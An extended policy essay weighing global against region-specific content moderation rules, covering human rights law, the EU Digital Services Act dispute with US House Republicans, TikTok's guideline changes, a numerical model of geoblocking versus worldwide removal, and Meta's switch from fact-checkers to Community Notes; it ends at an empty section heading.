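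Shielding children from gore is a legitimate aim, unlike shielding the police from criticism. Sander, following Kaye, thinks companies such as X are badly placed to judge threats to public order or national security, and should rely on those grounds only when a government has issued a legal order.

The filter is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would work. X could put a warning screen over the clip or restrict it to adults. If a warning protects adults just as well, the filter isn't necessary for them, though it might still be necessary for children.

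As for proportionality, the clip stays on the woman's profile, so she loses less than if the platform removed it. But if she has only 200 followers, she loses nearly all of her potential audience, and the public loses evidence of how the police behaved. The benefit is that some strangers avoid seeing an unpleasant clip, though a warning would have covered it anyway.

One reasonable conclusion from this argument is that X should replace the filter with a warning for adults. But X could also reasonably cite the leeway Sander gives to recommendations and argue that a platform need not recommend graphic footage to strangers.

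### Is the law too vague to decide cases?

In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, the legal scholar evelyn douek (2021) centers her objection on whether human rights law would ever make a platform's lawyer feel compelled to adopt a policy the company would not have adopted otherwise. Facebook should not need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong. In the hard cases, where the company most needs guidance, the legal authorities often conflict or offer none.

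Holocaust denial is one of her main examples. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee found that France had not violated Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by convicting an academic who denied the Holocaust. In 2011 it declared that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a German politician's conviction for denial. Facebook allowed Holocaust denial for years, which the 2011 statement would have supported, but banned it in October 2020 after long public pressure.

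The treaty is also a poor fit for some everyday moderation. Facebook reported removing 35.7 million items for adult nudity between April and June 2020. A government would struggle to justify banning most such content, but few people want platforms to be required to carry it. Courts also apply the tests one case at a time, whereas a platform making billions of decisions has to choose which errors it would rather make.

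douek suspects that the vagueness helps to explain why companies like the idea. Twitter's chief executive said in 2018 that the company's values should be rooted in human rights law, and Facebook made similar statements. Yet researchers who observed Facebook's staff writing rules did not see them refer to concrete human rights norms. A company can borrow the law's prestige and change very little.

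Defenders of international law as the global standard have answered its critics. Kaye, quoted by douek, points out that companies can draw on plenty of case law from UN bodies and from regional courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa. *To Protect Freedom Of Expression, Why Not Steal Victory* (Aswad, 2020) finds international law more coherent, and more protective of speech, than its critics had judged. Aswad would leave out the regional courts because the Guiding Principles refer to international standards.

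These two answers are hard to reconcile. Regional case law fills gaps but introduces disagreements. The EU's highest court has accepted automatic filters that block some content at upload, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint of speech. Leaving out regional rulings avoids that conflict but brings back the gaps. Kaye's compromise is to use regional rulings for guidance without letting them justify a departure from the treaty, but that doesn't help when the treaty is unclear.

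Sander's answer is the most persuasive because he accepts that human rights law does not always produce one outcome, and values it as a shared method for explaining and contesting decisions. douek agrees that the method is useful and calls human rights law the least bad option available. But she notes that many constitutional courts use much the same tests, so the benefit may come from having to give reasons rather than from this particular treaty. She also wants outsiders to check how companies apply it.

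In the Lagos example, the tests did rule out a secret rule and a rule meant to protect the police from criticism, and they required X to explain why a warning would not be enough. Human rights law can therefore support a global minimum with two parts. Companies would ban worldwide the few things that international law obliges governments to ban, such as child sexual abuse material. Speakers everywhere would also keep certain protections, regardless of any additional regional rules.

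Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a poor argument for identical rules, because whether a restriction is necessary depends on circumstances. When South Korea restricted the publication of opinion polls before an election, the Human Rights Committee accepted that such a limit could be legitimate, partly because the country's elections had been vulnerable to manipulation. The same restriction might well be unjustified in a country without that history. A company that applied Article 19 faithfully could therefore demote unverified polls in one country and recommend them in another.

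### Refusing a government

A published global standard may also help a company resist government demands. Kaye argues that companies can object more strongly by citing rights the government has promised to respect, provided they respect the same rights in their own moderation. A platform that removes posts for vague reasons, for example, has a weak case against a vague law. He also expects narrower terms of service to make it harder for officials to get a post removed worldwide by reporting it as a breach of the company's rules.

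douek finds this argument compelling, since it is often easier to see that a government is abusing its power than to work out how a company should apply Article 19 itself. Her example is from 2020, when Thailand ordered Facebook to block a group of a million members that criticised the king. Facebook invoked human rights law and said it would challenge the order. But it blocked the group.

The Thai case shows the main weakness of the argument. A government that can block a service or imprison its staff has little reason to care what the company has published. Pakistan blocked YouTube for three years, and Google responded by setting up a local version that was open to government demands. Each exception also gives other governments grounds to ask for their own. If Facebook hides Holocaust denial in Germany because German law requires it, Thai officials can ask for the same treatment of insults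 to their king. As douek points out, human rights law does not make clear which local laws are legitimate departures from the international standard.

Kaye's reply is mostly about procedure. A company should insist on a written demand that cites a valid legal basis, read it narrowly, seek help from other companies and civil society, and consider every legal way to challenge it. It should put an official's informal complaint through the same process as a formal order, and publish what it did. These steps don't guarantee that the company will refuse, but they should slow compliance and make it easier for outsiders to see.

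This is a good case for handling demands the same way everywhere, and it lends some support to minimum protections for speakers. It gives little support to identical rules, because a company could keep them only if it were willing to leave any country that insisted on an exception.

### Harm that crosses borders

Suppose someone posts the home address of a woman in Windsor, Ontario, with a call to attack her. If the platform geoblocks the post in Canada, people in Detroit, just across the river, can still see it. She remains in danger as long as the post is up anywhere a likely attacker might read it.

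Conversations cross borders too. If a platform hides a post in only one country, readers there see replies to a post they can't read. Facebook's head of policy, whom douek quotes, has argued that the "borderless and dynamic nature" of social media requires globally applied standards.

People disagree about what counts as harm, which makes a single global rule difficult. Douek cites the case of a woman in India who reported a photo of herself in a pool with a man, both fully clothed, after someone sent it to her family and employer to harass her. Most people elsewhere would see nothing wrong with the picture, and a worldwide ban on such photos would be absurd. A rule against sharing pictures to harass someone would work better across countries, but a moderator would still need to know why this picture was harmful.

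Governments can use the same argument about cross-border harm. Thailand could say that an insult to its king does damage wherever people can read it. Kaye warns that removing content worldwide under one country's law would favour the most restrictive censors. He would require anyone who wants content removed to ask in each relevant country, through its regular legal process. That is reasonable to ask of a government, but the woman in Windsor could have to pursue cases in several countries while her address is still online.

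A better answer is to limit identical rules to content whose harm depends little on local norms and which very few countries would defend. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, and direct, credible threats are another. Platforms already use PhotoDNA to compare uploads with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images and block any matches. It works in every country because an image of abuse is illegal whatever the caption. Kaye notes that the same technique is much harder to apply to "extremist" content, where a propaganda video and a news report may use the same footage.

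Cross-border harm is the strongest of the five reasons to apply identical rules to this narrow class of content, but it is a weaker reason when content does most of its damage in one place. A false rumour about a village shopkeeper, for example, will mostly hurt him among people who live nearby, so a geoblock may be enough.

### One rule to learn and check

Finally, a single rule is easier to publish, teach to moderators, apply on appeal and audit. If a platform operates in 30 countries and five of its 20 content rules differ in every country, its staff have to maintain 165 versions, 15 shared and 150 national. Moderators often have only minutes to decide on a post, so every additional version makes mistakes more likely.

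A single global rule saves less work than it seems to, because applying it can still require a lot of local detail. Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character, has been used as an antisemitic symbol and, in Hong Kong, as a pro-democracy emblem. A platform that bans "hateful symbols" worldwide still has to tell moderators how to distinguish these uses. The local detail moves from the published rule into internal guidance, which users can't see.

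A single global standard also reduces the work of auditing, but only if a worldwide average is enough. To estimate an error rate to within about five percentage points, an auditor needs a random sample of roughly 400 decisions. Checking 20 global rules would take 8,000 decisions, compared with 66,000 for the 165 versions. But a worldwide average could hide very poor enforcement in one language. Checking each rule in each country takes 600 samples, or 240,000 decisions, whether the rules are identical or not.

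Defenders can fairly reply that a common format still helps. If platforms record the rule, evidence, action and appeal result for every decision in the same way, outsiders can compare countries without learning 30 different systems. Kaye suggested an independent "social media council" to hear complaints across the industry, which would be far easier to run with such records. But this argument supports identical procedures much more than identical rules, because an auditor could compare how X handled the same clip in Lagos and Lisbon even if Nigeria and Portugal required different outcomes.

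## The case for rules that differ by region

Supporters of regional rules give four main reasons for treating the same clip differently in Nigeria and Portugal. People in each country are entitled to set their own limits on speech, and the same words can be more dangerous in one place than in another. Global rules tend to reflect the norms of whoever wrote them, and a company with one rulebook may end up applying the strictest country's law to everyone.

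### Who may set the limits

Germany bans Holocaust denial, and Denmark has made it illegal to burn the Quran. American law is much more permissive. In 1977 the Supreme Court sided with neo-Nazis who wanted to march through Skokie, a Chicago suburb where many Holocaust survivors lived. *Talking past each other* (Propp, 2025) points out that the American position is unusual among democracies. German voters can elect a parliament that repeals the ban, and a German defendant can challenge it in court, but neither has much say over Meta's Community Standards. If Meta applied American norms in Germany, it would overrule a choice Germans made for themselves.

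One objection is that many governments are not democratic. Vietnam's government could also say it speaks for its people when it asks Meta to hide 100 pages linked to its critics.

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who handled such disputes, gives a partial answer in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. She writes that free-expression lawyers generally don't fight another country's speech limits if the country enacted them democratically, its courts can review them, and human rights law permits them. The Vietnamese demand fails the first condition. The German ban meets the first two, but whether it meets the third is disputed, as the conflicting rulings on Holocaust denial show.

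A company that uses these conditions has to judge governments, which is uncomfortable for a business. It would do better to judge each law and the procedure behind it, because elected governments abuse their powers too. In Brookings' *History explains why global content moderation cannot work*, the historian Heidi Tworek mentions takedown requests from the Indian government that seemed designed to hide the truth about Covid-19 deaths. To avoid being blocked, a company will sometimes give in to a demand that fails the conditions, but it can't then fairly claim to be respecting local democracy.

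The argument also covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It applies only to limits set by a legislature or court. If X decided on its own that Portuguese users should see less violence than Danes, Portuguese voters would have had no say in the decision. The argument also doesn't justify applying German limits in the United States, because German voters have no claim to decide what Americans may read.

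### The same words in different places

Tworek traces the trouble with global speech rules back to the telegraph. Capacity was scarce, so senders used codes in which one word stood for a whole phrase. From the 1870s, delegates to the International Telegraph Union tried to agree on a code that would work in every language. One proposal from the early 1900s would have built code words only from pronounceable syllables found in Latin and the Romance and Germanic languages. A French delegate justified leaving out the Slavic languages by citing a Polish tongue-twister, though Poles could pronounce it. In 1928 the union gave up and let senders use any code they liked, provided no code word had more than five letters.

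Tworek expects global terms of service to fail as well. The analogy is loose, because a code for shortening messages isn't a rule about what people may say, and a company can enforce a poor rule for decades. But the delegates could agree on the length of a word, though not on its meaning, and platforms may likewise find it easier to share a format for notices and appeals than a list of forbidden words.

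The danger posed by an insult, like its meaning, varies between countries. Suppose 1,000 posts a day use the same insult in each of two countries. One post is part of a real threat in the calmer country, compared with 200 in the other, which is in the middle of a violent election. Demoting every post with the insult would suppress 999 harmless posts to catch one threatening post in the first country, and 800 to catch 200 in the second. A platform with one rule for both must either suppress a lot of speech for almost no benefit in the first country or leave 200 threatening posts a day circulating in the second.

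Defenders of global rules can reply that the rule should cover threats rather than particular insults, with local moderators deciding what counts as a threat. Some of Tworek's examples support them. Facebook failed to stop people using it to promote violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia, and companies often had too few moderators who could read their users' languages. More of these moderators would have helped even if the rules had stayed the same. In May 2021 Instagram deleted posts commemorating missing and murdered Indigenous women in Canada, and blamed a processing error. If that explanation is right, the case is weak evidence of cultural misunderstanding, although many Indigenous women felt that the company had silenced them again.

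TikTok has varied its election work by country while keeping the same written rules. Documents that the US House Judiciary Committee obtained by subpoena include TikTok's account of preparing for three European elections in 2023. The company rates each election on factors such as political stability, candidates' safety and past interference. It brought in local experts to train staff for the Polish and Slovak votes and added pages of election information to the app. For Luxembourg, where it found no specific risk, it relied on its usual measures. The effort may not have achieved much, since the 518,000 people who opened the Polish page stayed for an average of 14 seconds.

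Context is therefore a strong reason to hire local moderators, but a weaker reason to write separate rules. Rules such as the ban on "hateful symbols" are an exception, because moderators need separate instructions for each country to apply them. Those instructions are already regional rules, and the company should publish them.

### Whose norms a global rule contains

The French delegate's view of Polish also shows how a supposedly universal standard can favour the people who write it. American platforms have written most of the rules for social media, and Tworek argues that their nudity rules have a distinctly American history.

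Americans have often objected to sexual material, while European lawmakers have worried more about incitement and hatred. In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Act, which barred "obscene, lewd, or lascivious" material from the mail. Officials applied it to information about contraception and sometimes to anatomy textbooks. Henry Miller's novel *Tropic of Cancer* came out in France in 1934, but the Supreme Court did not lift the American ban until 1964. After Janet Jackson's breast was exposed during the 2004 Super Bowl, the public sent more than 1.4 million comments to the broadcasting regulator. Facebook began writing more systematic terms in 2008, after a dispute over photographs of breastfeeding mothers. Germany's 2017 law on social media, by contrast, covered 22 existing speech offences, none of which concerned sexually explicit content.

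Platforms also extend American law to other countries through their own rules. Keller notes that people in other countries often complain about losing lawful posts because platforms enforce American copyright law worldwide.

However, a rule's origin doesn't make it wrong. Many governments are stricter about nudity than the United States, so Instagram's rule may suit more of its users than a German one would. It matters more whether people outside the United States can influence the rules and whether they suffer more of the mistakes.

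For *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, Farhana Shahid and Aditya Vashistha (2023) interviewed 19 Bangladeshis whom Facebook had restricted for breaking its Community Standards. The interviewees saw Facebook's moderation, by both people and software, as centred on Western norms. They felt that it reinforced existing inequalities of power, repeated historical injustices and erased the expression of minorities. Shahid and Vashistha conclude that uniform moderation perpetuates colonial power relations and that companies need to rethink it fundamentally.

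The study is good evidence of how moderation looks to people who usually have no voice in the debate, but not of how often Facebook gets things wrong in Bangladesh. Facebook had penalised all the participants, so they had more reason than most users to be critical, and the study had no comparison group in a Western country. To show unequal treatment, researchers would need to follow similar posts in Bengali and English and compare removals and appeals.

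A harder objection is that regional rules give more power to whoever is strongest in the region. A religious minority in Bangladesh might do worse under rules written to satisfy the national majority than under rules written in California. Supporters can answer that the affected people, including minorities, should help write the rules. That is reasonable, but a company could do this by giving Bangladeshis a say in the global rules. The argument supports a separate Bangladeshi rule only where Bangladeshis, after a fair hearing, want something that others don't.

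### One strict law for everyone

Suppose ten countries each forbid a different 2% of posts. A platform with regional rules hides 2% from each user. A platform that applies one set of rules everywhere and wants to avoid fines has to hide 20% from everyone, although no country forbids more than 2%. Strong defenders of free speech can accept this argument for regional rules, because such rules would protect people from other countries' laws.

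The spread of strict European rules to other countries is often called the Brussels effect. For example, many American websites show cookie banners because of EU privacy law. Since 2025, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee have argued that the DSA is spreading European speech rules in the same way, and their complaint has contributed to American diplomatic pressure on the EU.

The committee's Republican staff published their first report in July 2025. As Propp summarises it, they argued that platforms generally have one set of terms for the whole world, and that the DSA's fines give them a strong reason to write those terms to suit European regulators. They offered five main examples:

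- In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, warned Elon Musk that "spillovers" from a live interview with Donald Trump on X could lead to measures under the DSA. Breton resigned soon afterwards.
- A Polish state institute asked TikTok to remove a post claiming that electric cars were neither ecological nor economical. TikTok refused.
- French police asked X to remove a post from an American account that blamed French immigration policy for a terrorist attack. X refused to remove it outside France.
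- German authorities decided that a post calling for the deportation of a Syrian family was incitement. The post is no longer accessible, but the staff acknowledged that the reason was unclear.
- A European Commission workshop treated a hypothetical post with the words "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

The staff conceded that none of these incidents had a concrete effect on speech in the United States. The last example is much less alarming in context. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats wrote in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* that the workshop's hypothetical user had also captioned a picture of a woman in a hijab "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly harassed a 16-year-old girl.

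The Democrats also make a weaker reply. They cite European Commission figures showing that platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative, to enforce their own terms, while orders from authorities account for less than 0.001% of removals. This answers the charge that officials are flooding platforms with orders. But the figures can't be used to detect a Brussels effect, because if a law leads a company to write stricter terms, removals under those terms still count as the company's own decisions.

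The second report, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), addresses the terms directly. Drawing on thousands of subpoenaed documents, the staff allege that the Commission spent a decade pressing platforms to change their global rules, and that TikTok did so. The allegation is easier to test if we separate what the DSA requires, what officials urged and what the companies chose.

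### What the DSA requires

The DSA's text gives little support to the claim that the law compels worldwide moderation. Keller reviews its articles and finds that the duties apply to services offered in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the law, wrote to the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, that it "applies exclusively within the European Union to all services provided therein". The Commission has also said that if content is illegal in only one member state, platforms should remove it only there "as a general rule".

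That last phrase allows exceptions. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU’s Digital Rules* (2025) describes two cases in which an order can reach further: the content is illegal directly under EU law, or the issuing authority considers that the rights at stake require a wider scope, as long as it respects international law. To settle the matter, more than 30 scholars proposed an agreement in which the EU and the United States would each promise not to apply its speech rules at the expense of the other's citizens.

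The Republican staff rely more on Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate. Under an explanatory paragraph, companies should also pay attention to misleading content, much of which is lawful. The staff reason that a platform can reduce such risks at scale only by changing its content rules, and that those rules are global.

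The first part of that claim is plausible, since Article 35 lists changes to a company's terms among the possible measures. But Article 34 concerns risks in the EU, and a company may meet its duties with a rule or ranking change that applies only there. The scholars also argue that regulators must not target particular views when they enforce these articles. They acknowledge that officials could abuse the articles, and want the law to state this limit more explicitly.

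The staff's best counterexample to Virkkunen's letter is the Commission's December 2025 decision against X, which they say requires the company to give researchers around the world access to American data. If they are right, the DSA has some effect outside the EU, but on disclosure rather than on what Americans may post.

### What officials urged

Officials asked for more than the law required, and some of their requests concerned American speech. In 2020 the Commission asked platforms how they would update their terms before Covid-19 vaccines arrived. A year later it asked TikTok about removing claims on vaccinating children, "starting in the US". TikTok replied that its rules already covered such claims.

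The most troubling episode in the House Judiciary Committee staff's account is from late 2022. Fact-checkers asked platforms to remove an American documentary about vaccines, and the platforms at first ignored them. The Commission then asked the companies to look into it and reply in writing. YouTube answered that it had removed the film for breaking its policies, and the staff say it did so worldwide. Whatever the film's merits, this was a bad way to decide, because there was no legal order that anyone could challenge. But it happened before the DSA's main duties applied, so it is evidence of official pressure rather than of what the law requires.

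Other exhibits are less damning than the staff's summary of them. In a June 2023 email about joining a Commission working group on generative AI, a Google employee wrote "we don't really have a choice". But in the same exchange, published in the House Judiciary Committee appendix, a colleague called the group a good opportunity for Google, and several wanted the company to co-chair it. The staff also call the disinformation code effectively mandatory, but TikTok declined five of the six measures under the code's first commitment.

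In May 2024 Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, visited TikTok in California. Her office had said beforehand that she wanted to discuss preparations for both the EU and US elections. TikTok's summary of the hour-long meeting covers the EU elections, children's safety and the media. It records no request about American election content, though it may have left one out. The invitation is weak evidence for the staff's conclusion that she wanted more censorship.

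At a workshop in May 2025, the Commission listed "continuous review of community guidelines" as a best practice. The staff's summary quotes this with "global" added in brackets. But a company could continuously review its guidelines and still limit any changes to Europe.

### What TikTok changed

The best evidence for a Brussels effect comes from two internal TikTok documents. In a survey quoted by House Judiciary Committee staff, TikTok described compliance with the DSA as the "primary motivation" for a round of updates to its Community Guidelines, which apply worldwide. A March 2024 summary describes the resulting update as "mainly related to compliance" with the DSA. TikTok published the update that April, and it took effect in May.

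The summary lists nine policies that the update added to the guidelines.

| Policy | What it covers | What TikTok does |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalising speech | Coded statements that demean protected groups or make unequal treatment seem normal | Bars it from the For You feed |
| Civic harm misinformation | False claims that undermine trust in the democratic process | Bars it from the For You feed |
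| Moderate harm misinformation | Includes media shown out of context and misrepresented scientific data | Bars it from the For You feed |
| Disordered eating | Extreme weight loss | Bars it from the For You feed; adults only |
| Harmful body idealisation | Promotion of idealised body types | Bars it from the For You feed; adults only |
| Overgeneralised mental health | For example, a quiz that claims to diagnose the viewer | Spaces it out in the feed |
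| Election misconduct | Calls to interfere in an election or vote illegally | Removes it |
| Hacked materials | Confidential information taken without consent | Removes it |
| Weight management | Trade in harmful weight-loss products | Removes it |

The staff present several of these as new rules that TikTok adopted to comply with the DSA. According to the summary in the House Judiciary Committee appendix, however, TikTok had already launched all nine over the previous year, and the update added them to the public guidelines so that these would reflect every policy in force. TikTok also disclosed more about enforcement and appeals, simplified its introduction to a ninth-grade reading level and added translations into Irish and Slovenian. These changes fit Article 14 of the DSA, which requires companies to explain their restrictions in clear language and the largest ones to publish their terms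 in the official languages of the member states they serve. At least one change narrowed a rule. TikTok clarified that it removes AI-generated likenesses of private people if it learns that someone used them without permission, because the old wording had risked "a lot of overkill".

The documents show that a European law led TikTok to tell users everywhere more about its rules, but not why it created the nine policies. TikTok launched them in the months around August 2023, when the DSA began to apply to it, so the law may well have influenced some of them, especially those on elections. The reasons TikTok recorded when it approved each policy would settle the question, particularly if they show whether it considered a version only for Europe.

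TikTok demotes videos rather than removing them under the policies that the staff criticise most, on marginalising speech and on media shown out of context, but most viewing on TikTok happens in the For You feed. Suppose a woman in Ohio posts a video that exaggerates a vaccine study's results, and TikTok bars it from the feed under one of these policies. If TikTok wrote that policy because of the DSA, European law has cut her audience in Ohio, even though no European official has seen the video.

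The evidence about other companies is weaker. The staff say only that Bing "may have" changed its terms. In reports to the Commission, YouTube described new policies on election claims and firearms as in line with its commitments under the disinformation code, and the staff infer European influence from this. But a company that has to report on its work will naturally list policies it adopted for other reasons. Alphabet, YouTube's owner, has told the committee that the DSA may pose a risk to free expression outside the EU, a more cautious claim than the staff's.

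### Whether one rulebook was necessary

The Republican staff argue that platforms effectively have to apply their rules worldwide. They say separate national rules would threaten privacy by requiring platforms to track where users are, would be prohibitively expensive to run, and could be evaded with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. If they are right, regional rules can't protect Americans from European law, and the only remedy is to weaken that law.

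TikTok's own conduct suggests that platforms can apply rules that differ by region. On 9 October 2023, it stopped recommending videos and livestreams from Israel and Palestine to users in the EU. This regional ranking rule was crude, since it presumably shut out doctors and reporters along with extremists, but TikTok introduced it within two days of Hamas's attack on Israel. Later that month, TikTok geoblocked five videos in France after a notice from the French authorities. The House Judiciary Committee staff themselves cite moderation guidance that TikTok wrote for the 2023 election in Slovakia.

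The privacy objection to regional rules is overstated, because a platform usually needs to know only a user's country, not her street. Determined users can evade a geoblock with a VPN, but Keller notes that big platforms normally use geoblocking anyway and that the EU's highest court has endorsed it. House Judiciary Committee Democrats likewise argue that a company can choose to apply a decision in Finland without affecting users in the United States or Japan.

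Cost is the most serious of the three objections. Keller thinks companies usually keep global rules for economic reasons. A company may find it cheaper to widen its own bans than to pay lawyers to work out what each country forbids. She has long worried that platforms will change their global rules to please powerful regulators, and thinks Europe may now export more speech rules than the United States does. But platforms don't always follow the strictest regulator. In January 2025, with the DSA in force, Meta announced a shift towards speech rules that President Trump preferred.

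For a company the size of Meta or TikTok, a global rule is largely a choice, and regulators can fairly ask why it didn't adopt a regional one. But the Toronto video app with 40,000 British users may have no lawyer in Britain and no engineer to spare for a separate feed, so it could easily decide to apply the British rule to everyone.

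## Choosing the territorial scope of each rule

The Toronto company can set the scope of each rule separately instead of adopting one rulebook for the whole world or a different one for each country. For example, it could remove threats everywhere but hide a casino's videos only where online gambling is illegal. For each rule, it first has to find out whether a global version could be lawful. If so, it can compare the damage that global and regional versions would do. It also has to check that the tool it plans to use works in each country.

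### When a global rule can be lawful

Let Rᵢ be the set of items that country i requires platforms to remove, and Kᵢ the set it requires them to keep. R is everything that at least one country wants removed, and K is everything that at least one country wants kept. A global rule removes the same set of items, G, in every country. To be lawful everywhere, G must contain all of R and nothing from K, which is possible only if

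R ∩ K = ∅

The two sets must not overlap. If an item belongs to both, the platform breaks one country's law by removing it and another's by leaving it up. If the sets don't overlap, the platform can comply everywhere by removing exactly the items in R, and it may also remove items in neither set under its own rules.

Holocaust denial could fail this test. German law puts it in R, and the 2021 Texas law against viewpoint-based removal would probably put it in K, if the courts ever let that law take full effect. Facebook, which bans Holocaust denial worldwide, would then have to allow it in Texas, but it couldn't allow it everywhere without breaking German law. Demoting it worldwide wouldn't work either, because the Texas law also forbids demotion. Separate rules for Germany and Texas would satisfy both laws.

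Regional rules have to meet the weaker condition that no single country requires a platform both to remove and to keep the same item. This assumes that each law applies only within its own territory. If a German court ordered a platform to remove a post worldwide and Texas required it to keep the post, no combination of regional rules could satisfy both.

Few countries require platforms to keep particular content up, so there will usually be a global rule that is lawful everywhere. It may still be a bad rule, because a platform that removes everything banned in any country imposes every country's bans on all its users.

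### Comparing the damage

Suppose a satirical video about a king gets 100 million views a month, 10% of them in the one country where it is unlawful. If the platform geoblocks it there, 4% of viewers in that country still see it, and 0.5% of viewers elsewhere lose it because the platform misjudges where they are. Suppose a second video advertising a fake cancer cure has the same number of views and error rates, but is unlawful for 98% of its viewers. The table compares the options for both invented cases, in millions of views a month.

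| Video | Action | Unlawful views that remain | Lawful views lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| King (unlawful for 10%) | Leave it up | 10 | 0 |
| | Geoblock it | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| | Remove it worldwide | 0 | 90 |
| Fake cure (unlawful for 98%) | Leave it up | 98 | 0 |
| | Geoblock it | 3.92 | 0.01 |
| | Remove it worldwide | 0 | 2 |

For the video about the king, worldwide removal prevents 0.4 million more unlawful views than geoblocking does, but it also blocks another 89.55 million lawful ones. It is the better choice only if preventing one unlawful view is worth losing more than about 224 lawful views. For the fake cure, worldwide removal prevents 3.92 million more unlawful views and blocks another 1.99 million lawful ones, so the threshold falls to about 0.5 lawful views.

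The threshold, w, depends on three rates:

w = (1 − u)(1 − m) / (u × e)

Here u is the share of views in places where the content is unlawful, e is the share of viewers there who escape the geoblock, and m is the share of viewers elsewhere whom the platform blocks by mistake. The total number of views cancels out, so popularity alone is no reason to remove something worldwide. With the same error rates, the threshold reaches 1 only when the content is unlawful for about 96% of viewers. Even if 20% of viewers in the king's country escaped the block, the threshold would be about 45.

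Compared with leaving the video up, geoblocking prevents 9.6 million unlawful views in the king's country but also blocks 0.45 million lawful ones. It is the better choice if preventing an unlawful view matters more than about a twentieth as much as preserving a lawful one. Geoblocking is therefore the best of the three options for any relative weight between roughly 0.05 and 224. An insult to a king would hardly justify a weight above that range, though child sexual abuse material would justify one far above it.

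The same method works for demotion. Suppose demoting harmful but legal content halves its views. Demoting it worldwide would block half as many harmless views as removing it worldwide, but it would also prevent half as many harmful ones, so the threshold stays at 224. A milder penalty is easier to justify overall, but applying it worldwide rather than locally is no easier to justify.

### What the count leaves out

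The count gives every view of the same kind equal weight. When someone posts the address of the woman in Windsor, one view by an attacker in Detroit could matter more than all the others. The 4% who get around a geoblock are unlikely to be typical viewers. They may include the people most likely to act on a threat or, if a government has banned a news report, the people with the most reason to see it.

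The count also depends on accepting each law as given. A company might reasonably decide that an unlawful view of the video about the king harms nobody, and give it a weight of zero. Leaving the video up would then do the least damage, unless the government retaliated by blocking the whole service. If the platform's other videos get 5 billion views a month in that country, and leaving this one up carries a 1% risk of a month-long block, the expected loss is 50 million lawful views. That is over 100 times the loss from geoblocking. Including this risk would be prudent, but it would let a government change the result by making threats.

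Other harms and risks are harder to measure in views. Worldwide removal deprives the satirist of her whole audience, even if she lives in a country that protects her work. Other people may decide not to make similar videos, and other governments may ask for similar removals. The company may also have misread the law or the video. Counting views still helps rule out extreme choices, since anyone who wants to remove the king video worldwide has to explain why blocking one view in the king's country justifies losing 224 elsewhere.

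### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

The calculation assumes that geoblocking works about equally well everywhere, but many moderation tools work better in some countries than in others. Meta has faced this problem in deciding how to handle false posts that aren't dangerous enough to remove. From 2016 it relied on outside fact-checking organisations. If they rated a post false, Meta could label it, demote it and stop recommending it.

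In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add notes to posts instead. According to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), experts have political biases, which showed in what some of them chose to check and how. The US programme ended on 7 April 2025, the day the first notes began to appear. Meta said it intended to introduce notes worldwide eventually and to keep fact-checkers in other countries until notes launched there.

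When Meta replaced fact-checking with notes in one country only, it also changed ranking. If a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta could reduce the post's reach, but a note adds context and never reduces reach. Notes can appear on almost any post, including opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers were not supposed to rate.

In November 2025 the Oversight Board accepted Meta's request for advice on which countries, if any, to leave out of the expansion, and how to weigh the reasons against one another at scale. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (policy advisory opinion) lists five factors the company had suggested: low freedom of expression, lack of press freedom, government restrictions on the internet, low digital literacy, and whether people in the country disagree in the way the algorithm needs.

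### How a note gets published

A contributor writes a note of up to 500 characters, with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it "helpful" or "not helpful". Meta's *Community Notes* explains that a person's ratings start to count once they have submitted ten. The algorithm uses past ratings to identify contributors who usually disagree with each other, and it publishes a note only if enough of them find it helpful, however many votes it has from people who think alike.

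For example, suppose 200 contributors fall into two camps of 100, and each of them rates two notes.

| Note | "Helpful" in camp A | "Helpful" in camp B | Overall approval | Approval in the less favourable camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 15 | 55% | 15% |
| Second | 55 | 50 | 52.5% | 50% |

A majority vote would favour the first note, but an algorithm that scored each note by its approval in the camp that liked it less would favour the second. Meta's formula, which it built on X's open-source code, is more complicated, and the company says it can't give a fixed number of votes a note needs. But the example shows why a large group can't publish a note just by outvoting everyone else.

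The algorithm has no information about what the camps disagree about. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) gives an example from a technical expert. A country might have a strong liberal-conservative divide, but if its contributors' ratings depend mostly on how they feel about a football star, the algorithm will test for agreement between his fans and his critics. A note that only liberals like could then pass if those liberals include both fans and critics.

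X's algorithm also models disagreement along a single axis, and Meta has given the Board no sign that its own version differs. The example could also include ten contributors from a religious minority that both camps distrust. If someone proposed a misleading note about one of the minority's festivals, and 70 people in camp A and 65 in camp B found it helpful, the note would have broad support across the axis the algorithm models, even if all ten minority members objected. Meta would remove the note if it broke the Community Standards, but as Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* points out, nobody reviews notes for accuracy. Experts told the Board that an algorithm could model several axes, so Meta could reduce this problem.

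The need for agreement also makes notes slow and scarce. One study cited by the Board found that X published only 8.3% of the notes people proposed between January 2021 and January 2025. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) cites research that puts the average delay at 15 hours, while a study cited by the Board puts it at nearly 66 hours. After 15 hours, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport attack in England, only one of the 1,060 posts on X by five prominent accounts that spread false information received a note.

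A slow note may still be better than nothing. Fact-checkers never reviewed most of the content in their queues, and some countries have few fact-checkers or none. Notes also restrict speech less than demotion does, which favours them under the proportionality test.

### The Oversight Board's country factors

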